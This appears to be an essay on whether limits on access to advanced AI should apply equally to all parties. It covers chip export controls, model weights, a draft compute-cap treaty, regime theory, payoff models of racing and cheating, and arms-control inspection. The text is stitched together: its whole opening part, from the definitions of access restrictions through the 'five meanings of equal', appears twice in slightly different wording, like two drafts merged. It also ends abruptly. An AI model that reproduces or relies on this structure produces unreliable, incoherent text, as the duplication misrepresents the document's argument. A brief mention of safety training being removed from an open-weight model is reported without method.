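# Should Limits on Access to Advanced AI Bind Everyone Equally?

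## What is being restricted, and what "equally" can mean

Governments and companies limit who may obtain advanced artificial intelligence. These access restrictions can cover the specialised chips that AI runs on, the use of a finished model, the files that contain the model, or the training of a new one. Most disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, observed that governments increasingly want a say in when such models come out and who may use them. The party that sets a limit is often the one that is ahead, so everyone else has reason to ask whether the limit binds all parties equally and whether its purpose is really safety.

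Limits on advanced AI can take very different forms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which no party could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run). The ceiling would be the same for an American company, a Chinese company and a university in Kenya, though it would restrain only those able to reach it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic to get a licence before giving its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to the letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. That order restricted access by nationality and did not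 require the US government to give up anything itself.

The two rules also differ in whether they restrict training or use, which considerably affects what a limit can achieve.

### Chips, use, weights and training

Chips are the most physical of the four. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the very narrow supply chain it relies on. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. A government with authority over one of these firms can stop the supply of new chips, and the United States has restricted sales of high-end chips to China since October 2022. This control is strong but not total, because China has an emerging supply chain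 of its own.

Control over chips is much weaker once they have shipped. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners.

Use of a model is far easier to control, because most customers never possess the model. They send requests over the internet, through an API, to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the developer can stop answering. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company switched both models off for all its customers, Americans included, that day. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access about two weeks later, when the government relaxed the controls.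 A handful of developers and cloud companies therefore control use, as does any government that can give them orders.

A model's weights are the numbers, up to trillions of them, that are learned during training and determine how the model behaves. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. The developer cannot recall a copy, because the model can run without contacting the developer and deleting one copy leaves the others intact. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models, whose developers publish the file, as having no undo button. Theft of the file would be just as irreversible.

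Safeguards on open-weight models don't hold up well after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training out of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. That model is old, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the safeguards on open weights as relatively easy to remove. For that reason, it treats preventing their misuse as a shared international interest. The developer decides whether to publish the weights, but after that nobody decides who can use them or how.

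Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* puts the cost of the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $40 million, and the total, including research and staff, at over $100 million. The few companies that can pay this much therefore control frontier training, and no treaty caps what they may train. Outsiders cannot see how many operations a training run uses, so enforcing a cap in practice requires some kind of control over chips, including knowing where they are and how they are being used.

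### Five meanings of "equal"

The simplest meaning is the same limit for all: nobody trains above 10²⁴ operations.

Parties can also accept the same final limit on different schedules. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bring every chip cluster above a small size into declared, inspected facilities, and they consider phasing this in, starting with the largest. Data centres with more computing power than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have ten days to comply, those with more than 10,000 chips' worth would have the next thirty, and smaller ones would follow.

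A third possibility is a limit in proportion to present strength. For example, a treaty could freeze each country's share of the world's AI chips. By Epoch's count, China would be entitled to roughly one chip in eighteen, or more if some of the untraced chips are Chinese. Every country would give up the same thing, the chance to grow faster than the others, but the weaker ones would be agreeing to stay weaker.

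Equality can also concern procedure. For example, every state that wants to train a large medical model might apply to the same body under the same rules, with each state having one vote in that body. The draft treaty sets the same ceiling for every state, but its procedure is quite unequal. The United States and China are the only initial members of its Executive Council, and each has a veto. Training runs above 10²² operations need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a French laboratory would need permission from both countries, while French inspectors would have no say over an American run. The draft allows the council to add members on terms its existing members would negotiate.

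Finally, "equally" can mean equal access to the benefits, where every country may use the best models on the same terms, regardless of who is allowed to build them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an institution along these lines, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would be a public-private partnership to bring current systems to societies that lack them. The paper acknowledges that access may do little where the infrastructure and training to use these systems are missing.

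These meanings can conflict, most sharply when "equally" means that the same numerical limit applies to everyone. A cap on new training doesn't cover models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and their draft would leave these in use and forbid only large modifications. They see no alternative for published models, since the weights are already public. But the owner of an unpublished model would keep a model that rivals could no longer lawfully match, so the uniform cap would protect the developers who trained first.

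The leader could reply that it is the one making the sacrifice. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. I think both complaints would be fair, because the leader loses the chance to extend its lead and the followers lose the chance to close it quickly. Which loss is larger depends on how long a model from before the treaty stays useful.

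## What is being restricted, and what "equally" can mean

An access restriction is a rule by which a government or company limits who may obtain advanced artificial intelligence. It can cover the specialised chips that AI runs on, the use of a finished model, the files that contain the model, or the training of a new one. Most of the disputes concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Li (2026) observed in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly want a say in when such models are released and who may use them. The party that sets a limit is often ahead in AI, so others have reason to ask whether the limit binds everyone equally and whether its purpose is really safety.

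A limit on AI can set the same ceiling for everyone or apply only to people of certain nationalities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which no party could train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run). The ceiling would be the same for an American company, a Chinese company and a university in Kenya, though it would restrain only those able to reach it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department instead restricted access by nationality, with no limit on Americans. It told the American company Anthropic to get a licence before giving its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to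 Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

The two rules also restrict different things, training in one case and use in the other, which greatly affects what a limit can achieve.

### Chips, use, weights and training

Chips are the most physical of the four. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the very narrow supply chain it depends on: the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. A government with authority over one of these firms can stop new chips at the source, and the United States has restricted sales of high-end chips to China since October 2022. China is developing its own supply chain, so this control is strong but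 not total.

Control over chips is much weaker once they have shipped. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller firms and unknown owners.

Use of a model is far easier to control, because most customers never possess the model. They send requests over the internet through an interface called an API, and computers run by the developer or a cloud company send back answers. The developer can stop answering. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, including Americans, the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that it restored access about two weeks later, when the government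 relaxed the controls. A few developers and cloud companies therefore control use, as does any government that can give them orders.

A model's weights are the numbers, up to trillions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. They fit in a file, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer. Copies cannot be recalled, because they don't need to contact the developer to run and deleting one leaves the others intact. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models, those whose developers publish the file, as having no undo button. The same would be true of a model whose file was stolen.

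Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one controls them, and users can also remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. That is an old model, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes safeguards on open weights as relatively easy to remove, and treats misuse of such models as a problem that all countries share.

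Training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of money. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* puts the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $40 million, and the total, including research and staff, at over $100 million. Control lies with the few companies that can pay, and no treaty caps what they may train. Outsiders cannot see how many operations a training run uses, so enforcing a cap requires knowing where the chips are and what they are doing, which in practice means some kind of control over chips.

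### Five meanings of "equal"

The simplest meaning is the same limit for all: nobody trains above 10²⁴ operations.

Parties can also accept the same final limit on different schedules. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bring every chip cluster above a small size into declared, inspected facilities, and they consider phasing this in, starting with the largest data centres. Those with the computing power of more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have ten days, those above 10,000 would have the next thirty, and smaller ones would follow in later stages.

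A limit can instead be set in proportion to each country's current strength. For example, a treaty could freeze each country's share of the world's AI chips. By Epoch's count, China would be entitled to about one chip in eighteen, or more if some of the untraced chips are Chinese. Every country would give up the same chance to grow faster than the others, but the weaker ones would be agreeing to stay weaker.

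Equality can also concern procedure. Under an equal procedure, every state that wanted to train a large medical model, for example, would apply to the same body under the same rules, and every state would have one vote in that body. The draft treaty sets the same ceiling for everyone, but its procedure is quite unequal. The United States and China are the only initial members of its Executive Council, though it could admit more later, and each has a veto. Training runs above 10²² operations need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a French laboratory would need permission from both countries, while no French inspector would have a say over an American run.

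Finally, "equally" can mean equal access to the benefits, where every country may use the best models on the same terms, regardless of who is allowed to build them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes something similar, a public-private partnership called the "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would bring current systems to societies that lack them. The paper concedes that access may do little where infrastructure and education are missing.

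These meanings can conflict, most sharply when "equally" means the same numerical limit for everyone. A cap on new training protects developers who passed it before it took effect, because it does not touch existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and their draft would leave these in use and forbid only large modifications. They see no alternative for published models, since the weights are already out. But the owner of an unpublished model would keep a model that no rival could lawfully match.

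The leader could reply that it is the one making the sacrifice, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their plan. Both complaints would be fair, because the treaty would keep the leader from extending its lead and the followers from closing it quickly. Which loss is larger depends on how long a model from before the treaty stays useful.

The imbalance is hard to repair. The treaty could forbid everyone to run models above a certain size, but this is again the same rule for all, and only the parties that own such models would lose anything. If the leader instead shares its models through an API, the others benefit but stay dependent, because the host can quickly cut them off. Sharing the weights would remove that dependence, but it would also permanently spread the capability that the treaty exists to contain.

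### Arguments for and against equal treatment

The legal argument for equality starts from the United Nations Charter of 1945, which bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. No state has legal authority over another, and a state takes on treaty duties only by its own consent. This equal legal standing supports an equal procedure better than it supports identical limits, because a sovereign state may consent to an unequal treaty. The Charter is itself an unequal treaty, since it gives a veto only to the five permanent members of the Security Council.

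A more practical argument is based on legitimacy. A government that thinks a rule is fair has a reason to keep it even when it could get away with cheating. This could matter a lot for AI, because cheating may be hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power some 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. They conclude that the search for hidden facilities becomes intractable as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. When violations are that hard to find, an agreement needs parties that want to comply.

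Whether equal limits make parties more willing to comply is an empirical question, and the evidence from AI covers only unilateral limits. The Cairo Review points out that Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fit just inside the American export rules, and that the rules give China a motive to build its own industry. So unilateral limits encourage evasion, but this doesn't show that equal limits would encourage less of it.

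Then there is protection against domination, by which political philosophers mean living under a power that someone else can use at will, even if they never use it. The same article gives the example of Starlink, the satellite network on which Ukraine's army depends. Its owner, Elon Musk, has said that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he turned it off. A country whose hospitals and software firms rely on an American model is similarly exposed. The article draws on the philosopher Laura Valentini, who argues that coercive economic arrangements may be impossible to justify to everyone who has to live under them. An equal cap on training would not remove the country's dependence, because only secure access or a model of its own would do that.

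The most common argument against equality is that parties differ in trustworthiness. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving organisations that are more than half owned by entities in China and other countries it regards as adversarial. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, the company reasoned that authoritarian governments can legally compel firms to share data or help intelligence agencies. If so, the same access would have very different consequences depending on who received it. The problem is that Anthropic itself judged whom to trust, and rivals will notice that it framed the ban as serving American leadership as well as security. An executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests the company was sincere, but a firm seeking dominance might accept that loss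 too.

Parties also differ in capability. A state without a large cluster cannot break a training cap, and giving it the same level of inspection as the United States would cost money and add little safety.

The point about danger can support opposite policies. Whoever is closest to building a catastrophic system poses the greatest danger, which suggests tighter limits on the leader, the reverse of what export controls do. Defenders of those controls answer, in the Cairo Review's version of the argument, that a leader a few years ahead has time to develop AI safely. But a lead that long is doubtful. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause.

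Weak parties will not stay harmless either, so an exemption for them would need an expiry date. According to the same authors, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 4×10²¹, below the level at which their draft treaty requires any monitoring.

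### Four positions

Most proposals come down to one of four positions, though few people hold any of them in pure form.

Some want equal limits, or equal obligations, for everyone. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes close to this, except that it gives the United States and China vetoes and sets a presumption against selling chips to states that have not joined.

Others would accept unequal limits if an agreed rule set each party's obligations and those who gave up more received compensation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* speculatively suggests that shared access to frontier models could draw states into an agreement. But these models can also be used for harm, so sharing access to them may pose the same risk that the limits were meant to reduce.

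A leading country or a small club of countries can also set limits. The literature review *International AI Institutions* treats unilateral regulation with effects abroad, such as export controls, as a separate approach from building new international bodies. It also notes that small clubs like the G7 can move faster because their members already agree on much. As suppliers of chipmaking equipment, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have acted in parallel to control its sale to China.

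The last position is that there should be no limits. Its nearest real advocates favour the open release of model weights in particular, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* names Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face among them. Even critics of American controls may still want some limits. The Cairo Review article, for example, rejects unrestricted access and asks for narrower controls and an audit of their real purpose.

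A party's position can depend on what is being restricted. Anthropic keeps its own frontier weights closed and supports export controls on chips. When the June order affected its own models, Anthropic accepted in principle that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to the procedure, which it said should be transparent, fair and set out in law.

A 2024 US government report found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor and act later. Waiting preserves the option to restrict a model that stays on its developer's servers, but any weights published in the meantime stay public.

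## Why states accept or refuse equal limits: regime theory

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so each government must prefer a limit on AI to what it expects without one, and must still prefer it after signing. Since the 1970s, political scientists have studied when this happens, mostly in trade, money and weapons. Some explain why governments that care only about themselves might still keep to common rules, while others explain why the rules so often suit the strongest states.

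### What a regime is

The standard definition of an international regime, from the political scientist Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), is a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" on some issue. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions or prohibitions, and procedures are the ways members make decisions together.

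The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has all four elements of a regime. Its principle is that superintelligence built too early would be disastrous, and its norm is that no state may build it. The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a rule, and the Executive Council provides the procedure. But the treaty would become a regime only if governments came to expect one another to comply with it.

For Krasner, principles and norms define a regime, so members can change the rules and still have the same regime. Under the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, the norm was that each member should treat all the others alike, but members later agreed to special treatment for developing countries. The industrial countries called this a temporary exception, and the United States insisted on a principle of "graduation", under which countries would take on the ordinary rules as they grew richer. Spokesmen for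 the developing countries wanted redistribution to replace equal treatment as the norm, which in Krasner's terms would have changed the regime itself. A treaty that set different AI limits for different countries would invite the same dispute over whether unequal treatment was a temporary exception or a new norm.

### How common rules can serve selfish governments

*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) assumes that governments are rational and selfish and that nobody enforces contracts between them, conditions that seem to make cooperation unlikely. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. If they play once, both cheat. If they expect to keep playing, cheating today can lose them the other's cooperation tomorrow, so cooperating may be the better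 choice if they care enough about the future.

That makes cooperation possible, but governments still fail to make deals that would benefit them all. Keohane explains why with an argument from the economist Ronald Coase. In one example, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The laundry could dry its clothes indoors for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, leaving each $5,000 better off without a regulator stepping in. But Coase assumed clear legal rights, perfect information and free bargaining, and world politics has none of these. Keohane therefore argues that if their absence prevents useful deals, governments have a reason to build institutions that partly make up for it.

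Such institutions make bargaining easier. A regime gives governments a regular place to meet, a staff and a body of general rules, so they don't have to start from nothing each time a problem comes up. It also groups related issues together, so governments can more easily concede on one in return for a gain on another. Deals that break the rules become harder to make, because the other members treat a single discriminatory tariff, for example, as a violation of the whole agreement.

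Regimes also supply information, which Keohane considers their most important function from the standpoint of market failure. He compares a government that cannot tell whether its partner will keep a promise to a used-car buyer who cannot tell a good car from a bad one. The buyer will offer less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars may not sell, and some trades that would benefit both sides never happen. A regime gives the government a standard for judging its partner, and often a secretariat that gives every member the same facts. Secretive governments are at a disadvantage because others discount even their sincere promises.

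Concern for reputation may also lead a government to keep a rule even when it would gain on that one issue by breaking it. A bad reputation harms only the violator and makes each of its later agreements harder to get. Direct retaliation, by contrast, is a weak way to enforce rules because it also hurts the government that retaliates. GATT members had used their formal provision for retaliation only once by the time Keohane wrote, and it didn't work. Fear of setting a bad precedent is also a weak deterrent, since most of the harm falls on others.

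Finally, since regimes are hard to build, members may keep an imperfect one rather than risk having none. This is why Keohane thought the postwar economic regimes could outlast the American dominance that helped create them. If he is right, unequal terms set at the founding of an AI regime could outlast the lead that produced them.

The argument applies better to trade than to a race to build powerful AI, because reputation restrains a government only if it expects to need partners later. A government that thought the winner of the race would never need anyone's cooperation again would be playing something close to the one-round game. Keohane also grants that regimes can serve narrow interests, as cartels of raw-material producers do. He explains much more about why governments would want common rules than about why those rules would be equal. In Coase's example, the legal right determines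 who pays to get rid of the soot, even though the soot disappears whoever holds that right.

### Who sets the terms

One answer is that a single dominant state sets the terms and carries much of the burden. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so bad partly because no country was both able and willing to stabilise the world economy. Later writers turned this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that a hegemon, a state far stronger than the rest, gains so much from international order that it will provide it even when others contribute little. On this view, a dominant United States might pay for AI inspections that benefit everyone.

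Duncan Snidal objected in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that the theory conflates two kinds of leadership. A benevolent leader provides order and lets weaker states benefit without contributing, while a coercive leader forces them to contribute and may take so much that they would be better off without the order. An orderly world is therefore no evidence that the leader is benevolent. Snidal also argued that a few medium-sized powers could provide order together. Keohane agrees that a small group of governments monitoring one another can do much of what a hegemon does.

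Krasner later shifted the question from whether states cooperate to what terms they cooperate on. The frontier in the title of his *Life on the Pareto Frontier* (1991) is the set of deals that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. Keohane had explained how states reach that frontier, and Krasner argued that power determines where on it they end up. A powerful state can decide who takes part and who moves first, and it can leave states that refuse worse off.

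His evidence came from global communications. In radio broadcasting and in photographing the earth from satellites, states disagreed about the principles and power was very unequal, so the strong did what they wanted and no regime emerged. But countries that transmit on the same radio frequency interfere with each other. Weaker states could disrupt the signals of strong ones, so the strong needed their agreement on how to allocate frequencies, and the terms changed as power shifted. This suggests that a follower gets a say in AI limits when it can disrupt something the leader wants. A country that can train a dangerous model is in that position, but a country with no large computing cluster is not, even if it has a good argument for equality.

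A weaker state may sign a deal without gaining from it. Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, argues that some states can remove the status quo from other states' options, and that the preferences of those states then carry more weight. His earlier book, *Ruling the World* (2000), calls this "go-it-alone power" and uses the North American Free Trade Agreement as one example. Once the United States and Canada had a free-trade agreement, Mexico could no longer choose a North America without one. It could join, or stay out and risk losing trade and investment to Canada. Joining could be better for Mexico than staying out but still worse than the earlier status quo.

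In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance (2001) credited Gruber with new insight into why states join institutions when balance-of-power thinking suggests they should not. He disagreed with Gruber's explanation of why institutions have multiplied and why states now so rarely combine against the strongest, but the narrower point about consent doesn't depend on that explanation. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a presumption against selling chips to outsiders, which would put Brazil in much the same position as Mexico. Brazil could join or refuse, but it could no longer stay outside and buy chips as before.

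### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far each state has cared only about what it gets itself. Krasner notes that regimes cannot matter at all if states care only about the gap between themselves and others, because whatever one gains, another loses. Most rivals are somewhere in between. Joseph Grieco gave a simple formula for this in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

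V is the state's own payoff, W is its rival's, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. U is the outcome's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If k is zero, the state ignores its rival's payoff. The larger k is, the more the state dislikes being behind.

Suppose two equally strong states are racing to build advanced AI, and the race would leave each with a payoff of 1. An equal limit would save them money and trouble and give each a payoff of 3. There is no gap between their payoffs with or without the limit, so k makes no difference, and both accept the limit however much they distrust each other.

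Now suppose the limit would give 5 to one state and 2 to the other. The second state would get double the 1 it gets from racing, but it would end up 3 behind the first. The deal is worth 2 − 3k to it, so it accepts only if k is at most 1/3. A more suspicious state, with a higher k, would refuse.

The situation changes when one state is ahead and would win the race, with payoffs of 4 for the leader and 0 for the follower. If k is 0.25 for both, winning is worth 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5 to the leader, because it also values its 4-point lead. The equal deal is still worth only 3, so the leader refuses it.

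It might change its mind if the race were dangerous. Let p be the probability that racing ends in a catastrophe that lowers each side's payoff by 10, and assume that a deal eliminates this danger.

| Outcome | Payoffs (leader, follower) | Worth to the leader | Worth to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4, 0 | 5 − 10p | −1 − 10p |
| Equal deal | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unequal deal | 5, 2 | 5.75 | 1.25 |

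The leader prefers the equal deal only if 5 − 10p is less than 3, so p must be above 0.2. In general, the threshold is 0.1 + 0.4k. A leader that ignored its rival would stop racing at a risk just above 10%, while one with a k of 1 would accept a risk of up to 50%. Rivalry therefore makes the leader accept more danger. The leader also acts on its own estimate of p, so a government that thinks the danger is 5% will keep racing even if the true figure is 30%.

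Both states accept the unequal deal even when there is no danger (p = 0). The leader gets 5.75 from the deal, against 5 from racing, and the follower gets 1.25, against −1. The unequal deal has a larger total than the equal one, 7 instead of 6, but it doesn't need the larger total to be acceptable, since splitting 6 into 5.5 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower would also beat racing for both.

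The follower now accepts the 5-to-2 deal at any k, because the race would leave it even further behind. When the two were equal, it would have refused that deal if its k was above 1/3. A follower with a k of 0.5 illustrates Gruber's point. It values the deal at 0.5, less than the 1 it could expect before its rival pulled ahead, but it signs because the race between equals is no longer available.

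Evenly matched states can therefore agree on an equal limit easily, but a confident leader is hard to persuade unless it is frightened. An equal limit can also appeal to states that don't yet know who is ahead. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning 4 or ending up with 0, and there is no catastrophe, racing is worth 2 on average whatever k is, so both prefer the equal deal at 3. Keohane similarly describes governments as joining regimes partly behind a "veil of ignorance", unable to predict exactly how much the rules will disadvantage them. This favours agreeing on AI limits early, though the danger is also harder to demonstrate then.

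The formula counts a lead as a gain just as it counts a deficit as a loss. But Grieco himself saw states as mainly defensive, more afraid of falling behind than eager to get ahead. If the leader in the example places no value on its lead as such, winning is worth 4 instead of 5, and it accepts the equal deal once the risk, p, is above 10%. A leader that does value its lead accepts only above 20%.

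Scholars dispute how often k is large enough to matter. Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that worries about gaps block cooperation mainly when there are only two important states. Among many states of similar size, a country that gains slightly less than its partner still gains on everyone else, and if it refuses to cooperate, it falls behind those that do. If he is right, these worries are less likely to block an agreement among, say, Brazil, India and the European countries than one between the United States and China, which are close to a two-player contest in frontier AI.

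Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) offers an explanation of where k comes from. States in his model care only about their own welfare, but a rival may be able to use its lead to attack them later. If war would do little enough damage to be worth fighting, a gap now can lead to a loss later, so states behave as if k were high. They can ignore the gap and cooperate if war would be too damaging to be a real option. On this account, k depends on what a rival could do with its lead. A rival's lead in office software might reduce a country's exports, whereas a lead that let the rival disable the country's military networks could end its independence. Governments disagree about which of these advanced AI resembles, so they may also disagree about how much the gap in a proposed deal matters.

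The example's most serious omission is cheating. It also has only two players, although private companies do most of the racing, and it assumes that everyone knows the payoffs and that a deal removes all the danger. If a deal left a 5% chance of catastrophe, the leader would have to put the danger of racing above 25% to prefer the deal.

### Cheating, and what inspectors see

In the earlier example of two equal states with a k of 0.25, the equal deal is worth 3 to each. If one state signs but secretly keeps racing and nobody notices, it wins, and the outcome is worth 5 to it and −1 to the honest state. If the other state catches it in time, the open race resumes, which is worth 1 to each. With a probability q of getting caught, cheating is worth 5 − 4q, so the deal is safe only if q is at least one half. If undetected cheating gave a payoff of 8 instead of 4, q would have to be about 78%.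 Inspections therefore have to be better when a state could gain more by breaking a limit.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states rarely limit their weapons because inspectors see too much. Inspectors who visit a military base to check that it has no forbidden missiles also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating is not enough to explain the rarity, they argue, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect.

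Their model has one state that may arm and one that watches it. Leaving out a discount for the future, the first state keeps the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − c

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs c and succeeds with probability λ in each round, and G is what the state would gain from the new weapons compared with being caught and punished. On the left, S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, which is the most the cheater could be made to lose. The cheater loses S if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the weapons, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it, which happens with probability τ. Faster arming or more powerful weapons therefore require a higher τ.

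If spies and satellites can reach that level on their own, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the arming state has to open up, and an agreement is possible only if some level of openness satisfies the inspecting state without revealing so much that it would rather attack or outbuild the other than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. They show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

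Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The United States never got enough evidence to be reassured, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would expose its weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections because it could not otherwise be sure Germany was staying weak. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, and it became possible once both governments thought inspections would reveal less.

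These cases cover a large share of history's arms races, about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries by the paper's estimate. They show convincingly that governments worried about what inspections would reveal. They are weaker evidence that this worry made each negotiation fail, because earlier scholars had put much of the blame on domestic politics. Vaynman's later work also gives domestic politics a role. According to New Books Network's summary of her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, the uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

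AI looks like a hard case for inspection. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity closely resembles a civilian one and takes place near other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the related problem that states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. A data centre meets both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or a forbidden training run, and the building may also contain model weights, training methods and customers' data. A device that reported only the size of a training run would help a lot if both sides trusted it.

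### Five signs of a protective limit

A government or company that sets a limit knows why it wants the limit, but everyone else has to guess. This is the used-car problem again, since the government or company has to convince others that its rule is for safety. Two bodies of work suggest what might convince them.

In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry argues that a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or accept institutions that limit what it can do with its power. Under the third option, which he calls strategic restraint, the winner gives up some freedom while it is strong, and in return weaker states accept an order that may still protect it when its lead has gone. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd argues that a state can reassure a rival by doing something that a trustworthy state would do but that a state planning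 to exploit the rival would find too damaging. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return, which a government planning to invade Western Europe would have been unlikely to do.

Five questions to ask about a limit follow from these ideas. Is the party that sets the limit also bound by it? Does that party give something up by being bound? Can others verify that it complies? Is there a way for others to reach parity? And does someone other than that party control the decisions?

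Those who write a limit may have more than one motive, so the answers won't reveal a single hidden one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. The Nixon administration did so when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A limit on AI could likewise make a catastrophe less likely and help those who wrote it stay ahead. The five questions are more useful for finding out what they could do with the limit later, whatever they intend now.

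The easiest way to abuse a limit is to forbid others what you keep doing yourself, and a limit that also binds whoever sets it prevents this. But governments and companies can accept limits on things they don't care about. A developer that has finished training its best model gives up little by accepting a one-year cap on new training. Two leaders in a field can also bind each other in order to keep everyone else out, as the nuclear powers have been suspected of doing. And a one-sided limit is sometimes reasonable. A country that stops selling dangerous pathogens to strangers may have good reasons to keep its own vaccine laboratories open.

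A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity only if the limit would hurt an author seeking dominance more than a sincere one. A shop that sells below cost to ruin its competitor loses money, but nobody takes this as a sign of goodwill. Revenue lost by refusing to serve a rival is ambiguous for the same reason. It would be more convincing for a leading developer to delay its own best model while its competitors caught up, since a firm seeking dominance would be giving up the lead it wanted. It would also be a mistake to infer bad faith from a small sacrifice, because a sincere and sensible limit may require almost none.

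If nobody can check a promise, an insincere party can make it as easily as a sincere one. But refusing inspections is weak evidence of bad faith, as Iraq showed, and a company may keep outsiders away from its servers to protect its model weights from theft. Offers of inspection can also mislead. A party can open the sites it has declared and say nothing about the others. It can also demand inspections so intrusive that it knows its rival will refuse, and then blame the rival.

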